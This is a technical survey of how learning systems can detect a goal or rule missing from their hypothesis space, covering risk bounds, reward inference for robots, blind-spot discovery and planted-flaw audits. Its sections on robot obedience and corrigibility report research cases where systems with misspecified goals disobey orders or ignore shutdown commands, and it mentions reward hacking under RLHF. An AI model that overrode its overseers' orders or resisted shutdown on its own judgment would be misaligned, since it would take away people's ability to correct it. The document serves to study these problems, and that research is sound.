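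Another approach is to limit how steep the candidate rules can be. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (Kumar and Kargaran, 2026) considers rules whose predictions change by at most κ per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose κ = 2, and two examples are 0.1 apart but have labels that differ by 1. The predictions can differ by at most 0.2, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.8. Half the square of this minimum total, averaged over random pairs of examples, is a lower bound on the average squared error of every rule in the class. Larger groups of examples give tighter bounds, which under mild conditions approach the lowest average squared error achievable in the class. If the labels have a known range, the method also gives a confidence level for the bound.

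Their results on a bike rental dataset show that judging a class by a fitted model can be misleading. They tested 54 combinations of a prediction target and a set of input features, each with an accuracy requirement. In all 54, some rule in the class met the requirement on the dataset. In 39 of them, both of their fitted models missed it, so judging the class by those models would have meant wrongly rejecting it. Accuracy was measured on the dataset itself, so the result does not show how well those rules would predict new cases.

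### Noise or a missing rule?

A positive class risk does not prove that a rule is missing, since noise can also cause it. Kumar and Kargaran divide class risk into three parts: randomness that no rule could predict, information lost when the raw data are turned into features, and error from restricting the set of rules. A lower bound on the total doesn't show which part is responsible.

In their example of lost information, the raw data are two numbers, and the features keep only their absolute values. The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have labels 1 and −1, but both have the features (1, 1). If the two inputs are equally common, the best prediction from these features is 0, with an average squared error of 1. The labels look random to anyone who sees only the features, although the raw data determine them completely.

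Repeated measurements at the same input can separate noise from a missing rule. Any spread among the repeats is noise, whichever model the analyst uses. The lack-of-fit test compares this spread with the distance between the model's predictions and the average label at each input. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* fits a straight line to 11 counts of new bank accounts, recorded at six different minimum deposits. The squared errors around the line add up to 14,742, which the test splits as follows:

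| Source of error | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the averages from the line | 13,594 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3,398 |
| Spread among repeats | 1,148 | 11 − 6 = 5 | 230 |

If the true relationship were a straight line, both mean squares would estimate the variance of the noise, and their ratio would be close to 1. The actual ratio is 14.8. If the line were correct and the noise normally distributed, a ratio this large would occur only 0.6% of the time, so the true relationship is very probably not a straight line. Least squares finds the best-fitting line exactly, so the poor fit comes from considering only straight lines, not from the search.

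The repeats must come from identical experimental conditions, according to *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* in the handbook of the US standards agency NIST. In practice, the repeats may match only on the recorded inputs. If the drinks shop compares days with the same price but different temperatures, the effect of temperature will look like noise. The test also can't detect a term that matters only outside the range of the data. Exact repeats become harder to get as the number of inputs grows.

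Machine learning researchers use the same idea when they collect two labels for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a group of X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. The images might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One label per image can't distinguish these cases, because both produce an even mix of yes and no. If two doctors label each image independently, they disagree on about half of the images in the first case and none in the second.

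In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict such pairs, giving it one answer before it predicts the other. If p is the model's original probability for an answer and p′ is its probability after being given that answer once, the model's estimate of its own squared error is p(p′ − p). For the ambiguous X-rays, one opinion doesn't help predict the other, so p′ stays at 0.5 and the estimate is 0. For the clear ones, p′ rises to 1 and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is correct, because the true probability for each is 0 or 1 and the model predicts 0.5. The estimate is reliable if the model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated, even when the true rule is outside the hypothesis space. In a test where that rule was missing, two standard methods, an ensemble and a Gaussian process, were confidently wrong.

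A large estimate shows that the trained model is missing something, but it doesn't show whether a better rule exists in the model's class. Two doctors who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't prove that the label is right. Some questions can't have a second label because, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out about a patient's health outcome, the event happens only once.

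### Rules that agree on every observed input

Even unlimited data without noise can fail to reveal a missing rule if a candidate agrees with it on every input that occurs. Suppose the conjunction learner sees only the inputs (1,0) and (1,1). The true rule, "exactly one is yes", gives yes for (1,0) and no for (1,1), and so does the conjunction "first yes, second no". The conjunction is wrong on (0,1), but that input never appears, so the class risk on the observed inputs is zero and no test of fit can find a fault.

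The same ambiguity can arise when the true rule is in the hypothesis space. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. Growth is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 1.2 and D is 1. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. The learner's forecast depends on arbitrary choices, such as the value of D at which its search begins.

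"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports similar ambiguity in large neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

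Later experiments used training data that fit two known rules, so researchers could identify which one each model had learned. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small language models learned to turn statements into questions. For "the dog that can bark is asleep", English grammar moves "is" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The models were tested on new sentences that separated the rules. Among six-layer models trained on one mixture of data and differing only in their random seeds, most followed the grammar every time, but some never did. Three-layer models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a similar split among models trained to classify strings of parentheses. Some learned to check whether the parentheses were properly nested, while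 others checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing ones, a rule that accepts strings such as ")(".

Larger models may vary less between training runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions never did. However, variation between equally accurate models is still a problem in other fields, such as time-series forecasting (*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, 2026).

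Models that fit the same data can share a mistake, so comparing them may not show which new input to collect. For example, suppose 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the data cover only the inputs (1,0) and (1,1). The conjunctions "second is no" and "first is yes and second is no" both fit. They disagree about (0,0), so comparing them suggests collecting that input. But only (0,1) could show that the true rule is missing, and both conjunctions give the same wrong answer there.

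## Can a system that infers people's goals notice a goal missing from its list?

A robot can learn what people want by observing what they do, which is called reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. The system has a list of candidate goals, each with a reward function that scores the available actions, and it favors the goals that best explain the person's choices. If the person's real goal isn't on the list, the system may become confident in a wrong one. It can detect this by estimating how consistently the person seems to pursue each goal. If the person seems to pursue every listed goal badly, a goal may be missing.

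Most systems assume that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × reward of that action) / Σ exp(β × reward of each available action).

Here β measures how consistently the person pursues the goal. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action.

### Pushing a robot arm away from a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a table, and its list contains only two goals, a short path and a low speed. The reward is minus the path's length in meters for one goal, and minus the speed in meters per second for the other. The direct route passes over a laptop, so the owner pushes the arm onto a detour, which also slows it down. With β fixed at 10, the two goals make these predictions:

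| Path | Length | Speed | Probability if the goal is a short path | Probability if the goal is a low speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, fast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.5% | 0.6% |
| Direct, slow | 1.0 | 0.5 | 49.5% | 87.6% |
| Detour | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.9% | 11.9% |

The detour is unlikely under either goal, but it is 13 times as probable under "low speed" as under "short path". After five such pushes, the odds favor "low speed" by about 380,000 to 1. The arm then takes the direct path slowly, so it still carries the coffee over the laptop.

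A system that estimates β gets a different result. The value that best explains the pushes is 0 for "short path" and 0.8 for "low speed". At 0.8, the detour has a probability of 34%, barely more than the 33% expected if the owner chose at random. With these values, five pushes favor "low speed" by only 1.07 to 1. If the owner had chosen the direct, slow path every time, the estimate of β for "low speed" would have been as high as the system allowed.

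### Robot experiments

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, used this idea to interpret pushes on a moving robot arm. Estimating β and the goal together was too slow, so they estimated β from how efficient each push was:

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose the robot tracks only its height above the table, and someone pushes it with a force of 3 sideways and 1 downward. A purely downward push of 1 would have lowered it just as much, so in three dimensions β is 3/(2 × 9), or about 0.17. If the sideways force had been 0.2, β would have been 37.5. The robot converts β into a probability that its known features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability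 is low.

To calibrate the method, the researchers had 12 people each push the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of a cup. They then calculated β with that feature on the robot's list and with it left off. β was close to zero when the feature was missing and significantly higher when it was present.

In a further study, 12 participants corrected the robot arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from its list. In those two, the robot's path was significantly closer to the ideal one when it estimated β than when β was fixed. In the other two, the methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but didn't rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is unsurprising, because estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong goal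 but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot treats a person's input as unexplained if the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate goal. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

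When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list, β was low for every goal. But when they did this from a different starting position, some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the other paths ignored the laptop.

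A longer list makes this kind of mistake more likely. If the arm in the earlier example could also consider "take a long path", that goal would explain every detour perfectly. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a system with a more flexible set of goals needs more input, and more variety in it, to detect a missing one.

Once the robot has detected a gap, the person can teach it the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), they do this with "feature traces", which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the laptop feature, they would start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it away in several directions. The robot learns a function whose value decreases along each trace and adds it to the list. This assumes the person knows which feature they were trying to correct. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward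 Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught good features this way and found the process intuitive.

### A missing goal or an inconsistent person?

The method's main weakness is that a goal missing from the list and inconsistent behavior can both make β low for every goal. β is near zero for someone who always chooses the detour, but also for someone who chooses among the three paths at random.

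Repeating the situation helps to separate these explanations. A person choosing at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of taking the detour five times in a row, so five detours suggest a purpose that the list doesn't include. Moving the laptop would then show whether the detours follow it. If β is low here but high when the same person does a task whose goals are all on the list, general inconsistency is a poor explanation for the detours.

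But people can also make the same mistake every time. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a goal on the robot's list. The ideal path lowered the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration didn't clearly identify the goal. The gradual lowering could reflect poor control or a preference for smooth motion that wasn't on the list. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

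Observing more behavior may not show whether a goal is missing from the list. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for learners that infer a person's goals and habits together from behavior alone. If such a learner favors explanations that are simple overall, some unsatisfactory ones will always be available, such as that the person wanted to do exactly what they did, including their mistakes.

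A robot can also get evidence by asking the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. The model depends only on β times the feature's weight in the person's goal, so a product of zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they weren't paying attention to it. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, says which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If the person still ignores the feature, they probably don't care about it. These requests helped the robot recover people's goals in simulation and in a study with a real robot.

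In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks people to choose between two paths that differ in the features it is uncertain about. In simulation, starting from what the demonstrations left unclear improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. Both methods need the relevant feature to be on a list, although a language model can help write the list. They can therefore reveal that a person neglected a listed feature, but not that a feature is missing from the list.

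### When should a robot obey?

A missing goal can also make a robot disobey when it should not. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's goals from their orders, then does whatever best serves them. If its model is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, because it can learn from many orders and avoid repeating the person's individual mistakes.

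However, this kind of robot follows an order only if at least one candidate goal ranks it highest. In the laptop example, both goals rank the direct, slow path above the detour, so the arm would refuse an order to take the detour no matter how often the owner repeated it. In simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, though extra features can make a missing goal harder to detect.

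In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and fits a goal to each order separately. If the fitted goals often recommend a different action from the one ordered, the list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why a system that infers people's goals may still ignore an order to shut down. In one example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50 because θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows which. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty system believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever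 the person says. Orders can change its beliefs about θ, but no value of θ makes the action harmful under the faulty formula, so the system has no reason to accept correction.

The error reduces the result by 50 in the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so the average is negative whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch that the system may ignore doesn't help. If the system must shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action and then shut down the system if it disobeys. This yields 1 with the correct formula and 0 with the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this strategy fails if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the switch works.

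Carey also describes an error that testing the robot's predictions of orders would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's choices perfectly as long as the person chooses the good action, but then chooses the bad one itself. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to disable.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a system should treat a shutdown command as evidence about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues' case for some disobedience is reasonable for ordinary orders but much weaker for an off switch, because people need the switch most when the system's model is wrong.

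*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no system maximizing a single reward function can meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. It proposes using separate reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Even if the right goal is on the list, a slightly wrong model of how people act can make the system infer a very different goal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one, for example, if both rank all ways of behaving in the same order. By this standard, a wrong β is harmless if the rest of the model is right, because it only rescales the rewards. A wrong β did harm in the laptop example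 because the true goal was missing from the list.

An error in the discount rate is more serious. This rate is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose a system assumes a rate of 0.98. It can't distinguish a reward R from

R + c[0.98Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)],

where Φ is any function of the state and c is any number. At a rate of 0.98, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving a total that doesn't depend on what the person does. But if the person's rate is really 0.99, the cancellation leaves an extra reward of −0.01cΦ(next state) at each step. Since c can be as large as we like, this can outweigh R.

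*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that a tiny error in either the discount rate or the model of how actions change the world can produce a distance of 0.5, which means the rewards are almost unrelated. Small errors in the observed behavior can also matter greatly. For example, someone who slightly likes an outcome may behave almost exactly like someone who slightly dislikes it.

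These are worst cases, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Restricting the list of candidate rewards could rule out some of the worst mistakes, but as Skalse and Abate point out, the list must still include the true reward. A shorter list can therefore make the inferred goal less ambiguous but also increase the risk that the right goal is missing.

### Language models and goals

Developers often train language models on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when answers score well without being as good as their scores suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a result of making decisions with a misspecified model.

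*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a limit on the damage when the reward model can't express what people want but the language model can fully optimize the learned reward. The loss, measured with the true reward, is at most

max over answers y and y′ of {[r\*(y) − r\*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]},

where r\* is the true reward and r is the learned one. For example, if people value one answer 3 points more than another but the reward model scores them equally, the limit is at least 3.

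Language models can also suggest goals that nobody put on a list. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a system called GOOD uses a language model to propose goals during a conversation, remove those that no longer seem relevant, and rank the rest. A goal can therefore be added as soon as the person mentions it, but one they never hint at may still be missing. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares methods that are given a complete list of goals with methods that aren't, to separate the difficulty of proposing goals from the difficulty of choosing among them.

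*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether language models can name goals that a person has not stated. The model receives descriptions of the task, the person's plan for a robot and answers to questions about them, and must list all of the person's goals. One prompt tells the model that the person's goals may differ from those specified, and another tells it that the robot's goals are only some of the person's. A model could therefore do well with these prompts even if it would not notice on its own that a goal was missing.

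## How are inputs found on which a model is confidently wrong?

If a person's behavior fits none of the goals on a robot's list well, the poor fit is a warning. A classifier may give no such warning, because it can be wrong about an input and still report near certainty. Researchers call such an input an unknown unknown, and they call an input on which the model is wrong but unsure a known unknown. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) sets the cutoff for "confident" at only 65%.

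A classifier might be trained to tell cats from dogs on images that show only black dogs and white or brown cats. Color separates these perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use color alone. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. A better rule, based on the nose or whiskers, is in its hypothesis space, but nothing in the training data favors that rule over color.

Suppose this classifier is tested on 500 black dogs, 480 white or brown cats and 20 white dogs, and gets 98% of the images right. It is probably least sure about badly lit photos that obscure the animal's color, so a reviewer who checks the 50 least certain images may find no white dogs at all. A random sample of 50 would include at least one about 64% of the time. Comparing the classifier's average confidence with its accuracy might not reveal the problem either. It is right about 480 of the 500 images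 it labels "cat", so 96% confidence in each would be correct on average, even though it is wrong about every white dog.

Many organizations review only the cases where a model is uncertain. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a system that sends a photo to a person for checking only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples to label, usually favors uncertain cases too. Focusing on uncertain cases is a sensible way to refine a model, but it rarely finds confident errors.

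### Paying people to find errors

Random checks can find confident errors, but they take a lot of reviewing when the errors are rare. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, considers a system that screens web pages for hate speech for advertisers. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier correctly labels 95% of pages of each kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them, so a reviewer would have to read all 20,000 to find it.

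In 2011, they instead paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless.

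The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted for the hate speech task, compared with 9% of the pages in an ordinary quality check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The quality check drew equally from every level of confidence, so it included more uncertain cases than a random sample would. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Attenberg and colleagues concluded that the errors formed coherent groups and were not just isolated oddities.

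Workers can submit only the kinds of pages they think to look for. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them a starting point by approximating the model's confident predictions with readable rules and asking workers to find a counterexample to one. For the animal classifier, a rule might be "if it is white, it is a cat", which would prompt a worker to look for a white dog.

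### Searching groups of similar inputs

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method searches a collection of inputs that the model has labeled with confidence. It first divides them into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then selects which group to sample next, and a person supplies the true label of each sampled input.

This is a bandit problem with the groups as the options. The method starts by sampling one input from each group. After that, it picks the group with the highest value of

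(average reward from the group) + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of labels from that group and N is the total from all groups. The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the cost of labeling. The second term favors groups with few labels so far.

Suppose labeling is free, and group A has produced three errors in ten labels while group B has produced none in two. A scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and B scores 0 + 1.6 = 1.6, so the method labels another input from B. If B still has no errors after ten labels, it scores 0.8 and A scores 1.1, so the method returns to A. The full version also gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unlabeled inputs.

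The researchers tested the method on photos of cats and dogs, using a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colors. The method sampled often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats. It did better than choosing images at random, choosing those the classifier was least certain about, or choosing those least like the training data.

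The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If the features can't distinguish white dogs from white cats, earlier errors don't help the method decide where to look next. The collection must also contain some white dogs, because the method only searches existing inputs.

### Learning from corrections

A system that acts in the world can have blind spots that it can't detect with its sensors. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) describes work on this problem by Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft. In their example, a driverless car can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it treats them the same way, even though it should pull over for the ambulance.

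After the system is trained in simulation, people give feedback on its behavior. A person can take over when the system makes a mistake, or can demonstrate the task while the system compares each action with what it would have done. This feedback gives each situation a list of labels, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For a self-driving car, one situation may have nine acceptable labels from passing white cars and one unacceptable label from passing an ambulance, so a majority vote would classify it as safe.

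The researchers instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates how often safe situations and blind spots are each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose safe situations are mistakenly labeled unacceptable 1% of the time, and blind spots are labeled unacceptable 10% of the time. If a situation has ten labels, getting exactly one unacceptable label is about four times as probable for a blind spot as for a safe situation. The algorithm estimates the probability that each situation is a blind spot, and the system can ask a person for help when that probability is high. The researchers tested this in video games with a simulated human, so the results don't show how well it would work with real drivers.

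### From one error to others

One confident error can help locate others. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, asked online workers and a language model, GPT-3.5, to explain individual errors. In one example, a classifier correctly rated a message containing "I'm honestly so sad" as negative. With "dejected" in place of "sad", the classifier rated the message positive with 94% confidence. It may have made this error because it handles less common words badly.

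The workers and the language model each explained such errors, then proposed different weaknesses that the classifier might also have. They wrote new examples based on both the explanations and the proposed weaknesses, and the researchers added these examples to the training data. Across three language tasks, the number of confident errors fell by an average of 19.5% with the language model's examples and 16.8% with the workers' examples, without a loss of accuracy. The language model's examples cost less than a tenth as much as the workers'.

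However, most of the confident errors remained. The improvement also doesn't show that the hypotheses were right, since varied new examples could help even if the hypotheses behind them were wrong. The starting errors came from programs that swap words or alter characters, which may favor hypotheses about wording.

### Sorting errors into groups automatically

If a test set has correct labels, the model's errors are known, and the remaining task is to find out what they have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some of these models rely on the chest drains used in treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. The X-ray files may not record who has a drain, so nobody can look up the separate error rates for patients with and without one.

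Domino uses a network that converts both images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a phrase describing it get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of images with similar content, true labels and predicted labels, and describes each cluster with the phrase whose numbers match it best. In 1,235 tests on photos, X-rays and brain recordings, Domino found 36% of the known error groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photos, its first choice of phrase named the group correctly in about 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

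*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence, and looks for clusters. Both methods search for groups with many errors, whether or not the classifier was confident about them.

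These groups can be misleading because the methods select for errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photos of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it look as if the classifier always failed on such photos. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found in practice that even when a description fit most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. Different users also formed different hypotheses from the same group. A proposed description should therefore be tested on new images that fit it, including ones the model gets right.

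### Testing the methods with planted flaws

For most real models, nobody has a full list of the error groups, so researchers can't measure what share a method finds. Instead, they plant flaws in models and count how many the method recovers. They also test human and AI auditors this way.

Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect squares in simple synthetic images. They planted one to three flaws in each classifier, each by mislabeling every training image of one type, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained classifiers were almost always wrong on these types and about 99% accurate on other images. A method for finding the flaws could return ten groups of images. To find a flaw, it had to return one or more groups in which at least 80% of the images were affected by that flaw, and those groups together had to cover at least 80% of all the images it affected.

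They then planted flaws in classifiers trained on real photos from a collection called COCO. For example, a classifier that detects animals might have flaws for "zebras" and for "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder, but every method still found a much smaller share of the flaws:

| Method | Flaws found in synthetic images | Flaws found in real photos |
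|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Domino also overtook Spotlight in the ranking. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to the network Domino uses to represent images, because its training photos were probably more like those in COCO than like the synthetic shapes. In both experiments, the methods did worse when a classifier had more flaws, and most did worse on narrowly defined flaws. The methods often merged several flaws into one group.

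Even the results on real photos may be too optimistic. Only 65 of the 90 classifiers learned all their intended flaws, and the researchers excluded the other 25. The classifiers they kept had more broad flaws than narrow ones, and broad flaws are easier to find. Real models can also have many more than three flaws.

Planted flaws may also differ in kind from natural ones, a question Plumb and colleagues leave open. One reason to expect a difference is that a classifier trained on wrong labels must learn to recognize the affected images to give them different answers. The color-based animal classifier doesn't need to distinguish white dogs from white cats, so its internal representation may not separate them. Some of Eyuboglu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested trained photo classifiers, many of which had flaws caused by rare subgroups or misleading correlations.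 Grouping images by the classifier's own internal activity was almost 15 percentage points less precise than grouping them by an outside network's.

### Systems that propose and test explanations

Newer systems often use language models to suggest what causes the errors. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that runs experiments on an image model. SAIA proposes a feature that the model may depend on, creates or edits images to test the idea, and draws a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on new images with and without the feature. If the model's scores don't differ enough, SAIA starts again, for up to ten rounds.

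SAIA was tested on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that are not on a beach. Another language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those from three simpler methods and rated SAIA's better about 60% of the time for strong dependencies. SAIA also found unplanted dependencies in widely used models. One relied partly on classrooms to recognize teachers, and another, trained for driving, relied partly on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

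SAIA did less well when a model had two dependencies. It found both in four of the five models that needed both features, such as a wooden bench on a beach. It found both in only one of the five models where either feature was enough, probably because it stopped after finding an explanation that worked. It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the biases of SAIA's language model may limit the hypotheses it considers.

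*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to models that locate objects in images. A language model lists conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and the system derives others from descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each part of an image fits each condition. The system keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of real errors, on average 73% of its ten top-ranked examples for a group were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method.

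The benchmark's errors came from ordinary models run on more than 12,000 images and were not planted. But three experts decided which groups of errors counted, and the researchers replaced all other errors with correct answers. This makes scoring unambiguous, but a method gets no credit for finding a kind of error that the experts missed.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that methods like Domino take their explanations from a separate model, so the explanations may not match the reasons for the errors. CB-SLICE works with classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then use only those concepts to make a diagnosis. It groups errors that involve similar mistakes about concepts and names the concepts that contribute most to each group. It recovered known biases better than earlier methods.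 Its explanations are closely tied to the classifier's calculation, but they can only use concepts that the classifier already predicts.

Other recent systems sort language models' errors into kinds. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for errors in 12 models and has a language model describe each kind from pairs of similar questions, one answered wrongly and one correctly, so that the description captures the difference. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for AI agents and accepts a description only if it covers every failure in the group and excludes the most similar failures outside it. Groups without such a description stay unresolved, and a new failure may match no description. These leftover failures are a useful sign that the list of kinds is incomplete.

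### Estimating what remains unseen

A log of past failures can also show how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, is

probability that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of 200 logged failures are one of a kind, the probability is about 12/200, or 6%.

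To see why this works, suppose a certain kind makes up a share p of all failures. It appears exactly once among n failures with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of one-offs, and dividing by n gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1).

Each term is the probability that failure n is of that kind and none of the previous n − 1 were. The sum is therefore the probability that failure n is of a new kind, which is almost the same as the probability that the next failure will be.

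The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each is. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found in simulations that the estimate closely followed the true value and varied less as data accumulated. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that it varies a lot in small samples. Even with 200 failures, observing 12 one-offs is consistent with a true probability of anywhere from about 3% to 10%, assuming the number of one-offs varies as a count of rare independent events does.

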